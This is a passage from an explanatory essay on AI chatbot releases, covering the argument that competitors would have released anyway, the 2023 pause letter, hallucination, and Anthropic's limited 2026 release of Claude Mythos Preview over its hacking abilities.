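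The weak point in this argument is its claim of independence. Google was cautious until ChatGPT became popular, and Anthropic waited until another company had gone first. If one release makes the next more likely, the first company cannot excuse its own release by pointing to those that followed. Without ChatGPT, Galactica's failure two weeks earlier might have made other companies more hesitant.

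Even so, a public chatbot was probably only months away. OpenAI had planned to offer chatbots with GPT-4 in early 2023, and Microsoft had been adding language models to its products since the summer. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* observes that competitors can now match breakthroughs within months. The defense is therefore convincing as a claim that somebody would have released a chatbot fairly soon, but much less convincing as a reason why OpenAI had to do so that November or why Google had to follow in March. It also doesn't excuse the way a company releases its product, since a competitor's plans don't prevent the company from testing it with lawyers or giving clearer warnings.

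If one company's delay would achieve nothing, the companies could agree to delay together. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders soon signed it. The letter included the question, "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" It also listed accuracy among the qualities that developers should improve in existing systems.

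The question treats deliberate propaganda and unintentional error as one problem. The labs did not pause training, and a pause would have been a poor remedy for hallucination anyway, because it would have left ChatGPT, Bing and Bard online, giving the same false answers.

Critics say Anthropic's restraint did not last either. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it presented as frontier models.

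### Withholding a model in 2026

Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It published a 244-page document about the model but limited access to selected technology partners, in a program called Project Glasswing. *The Deferral Trap* explains that Anthropic had concluded that a broad release would not be responsible because of the model's hacking abilities. The partners were to use the model to strengthen their defenses before less careful developers had equally capable ones.

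Anthropic therefore assumed that others would catch up. Companies use the same assumption to defend an early release, but Anthropic took it as a reason to give defenders a head start. The restriction was brief. In June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced the launch of a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

This was closer to staged release than anything OpenAI, Google or Microsoft did with their first chatbots, but factual error was not the reason for it. Developers now measure factual error in new models, yet none of the leading companies appears to have withheld a finished model because its error rate was too high. Treating the two dangers differently makes practical sense, because if a model can find flaws in software, a few months' delay lets people fix them before attackers have the model. The public can't prepare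 for a chatbot's false answers in the same way, so a delay helps only if the developer uses it to make the model more accurate or to learn how people will rely on it.
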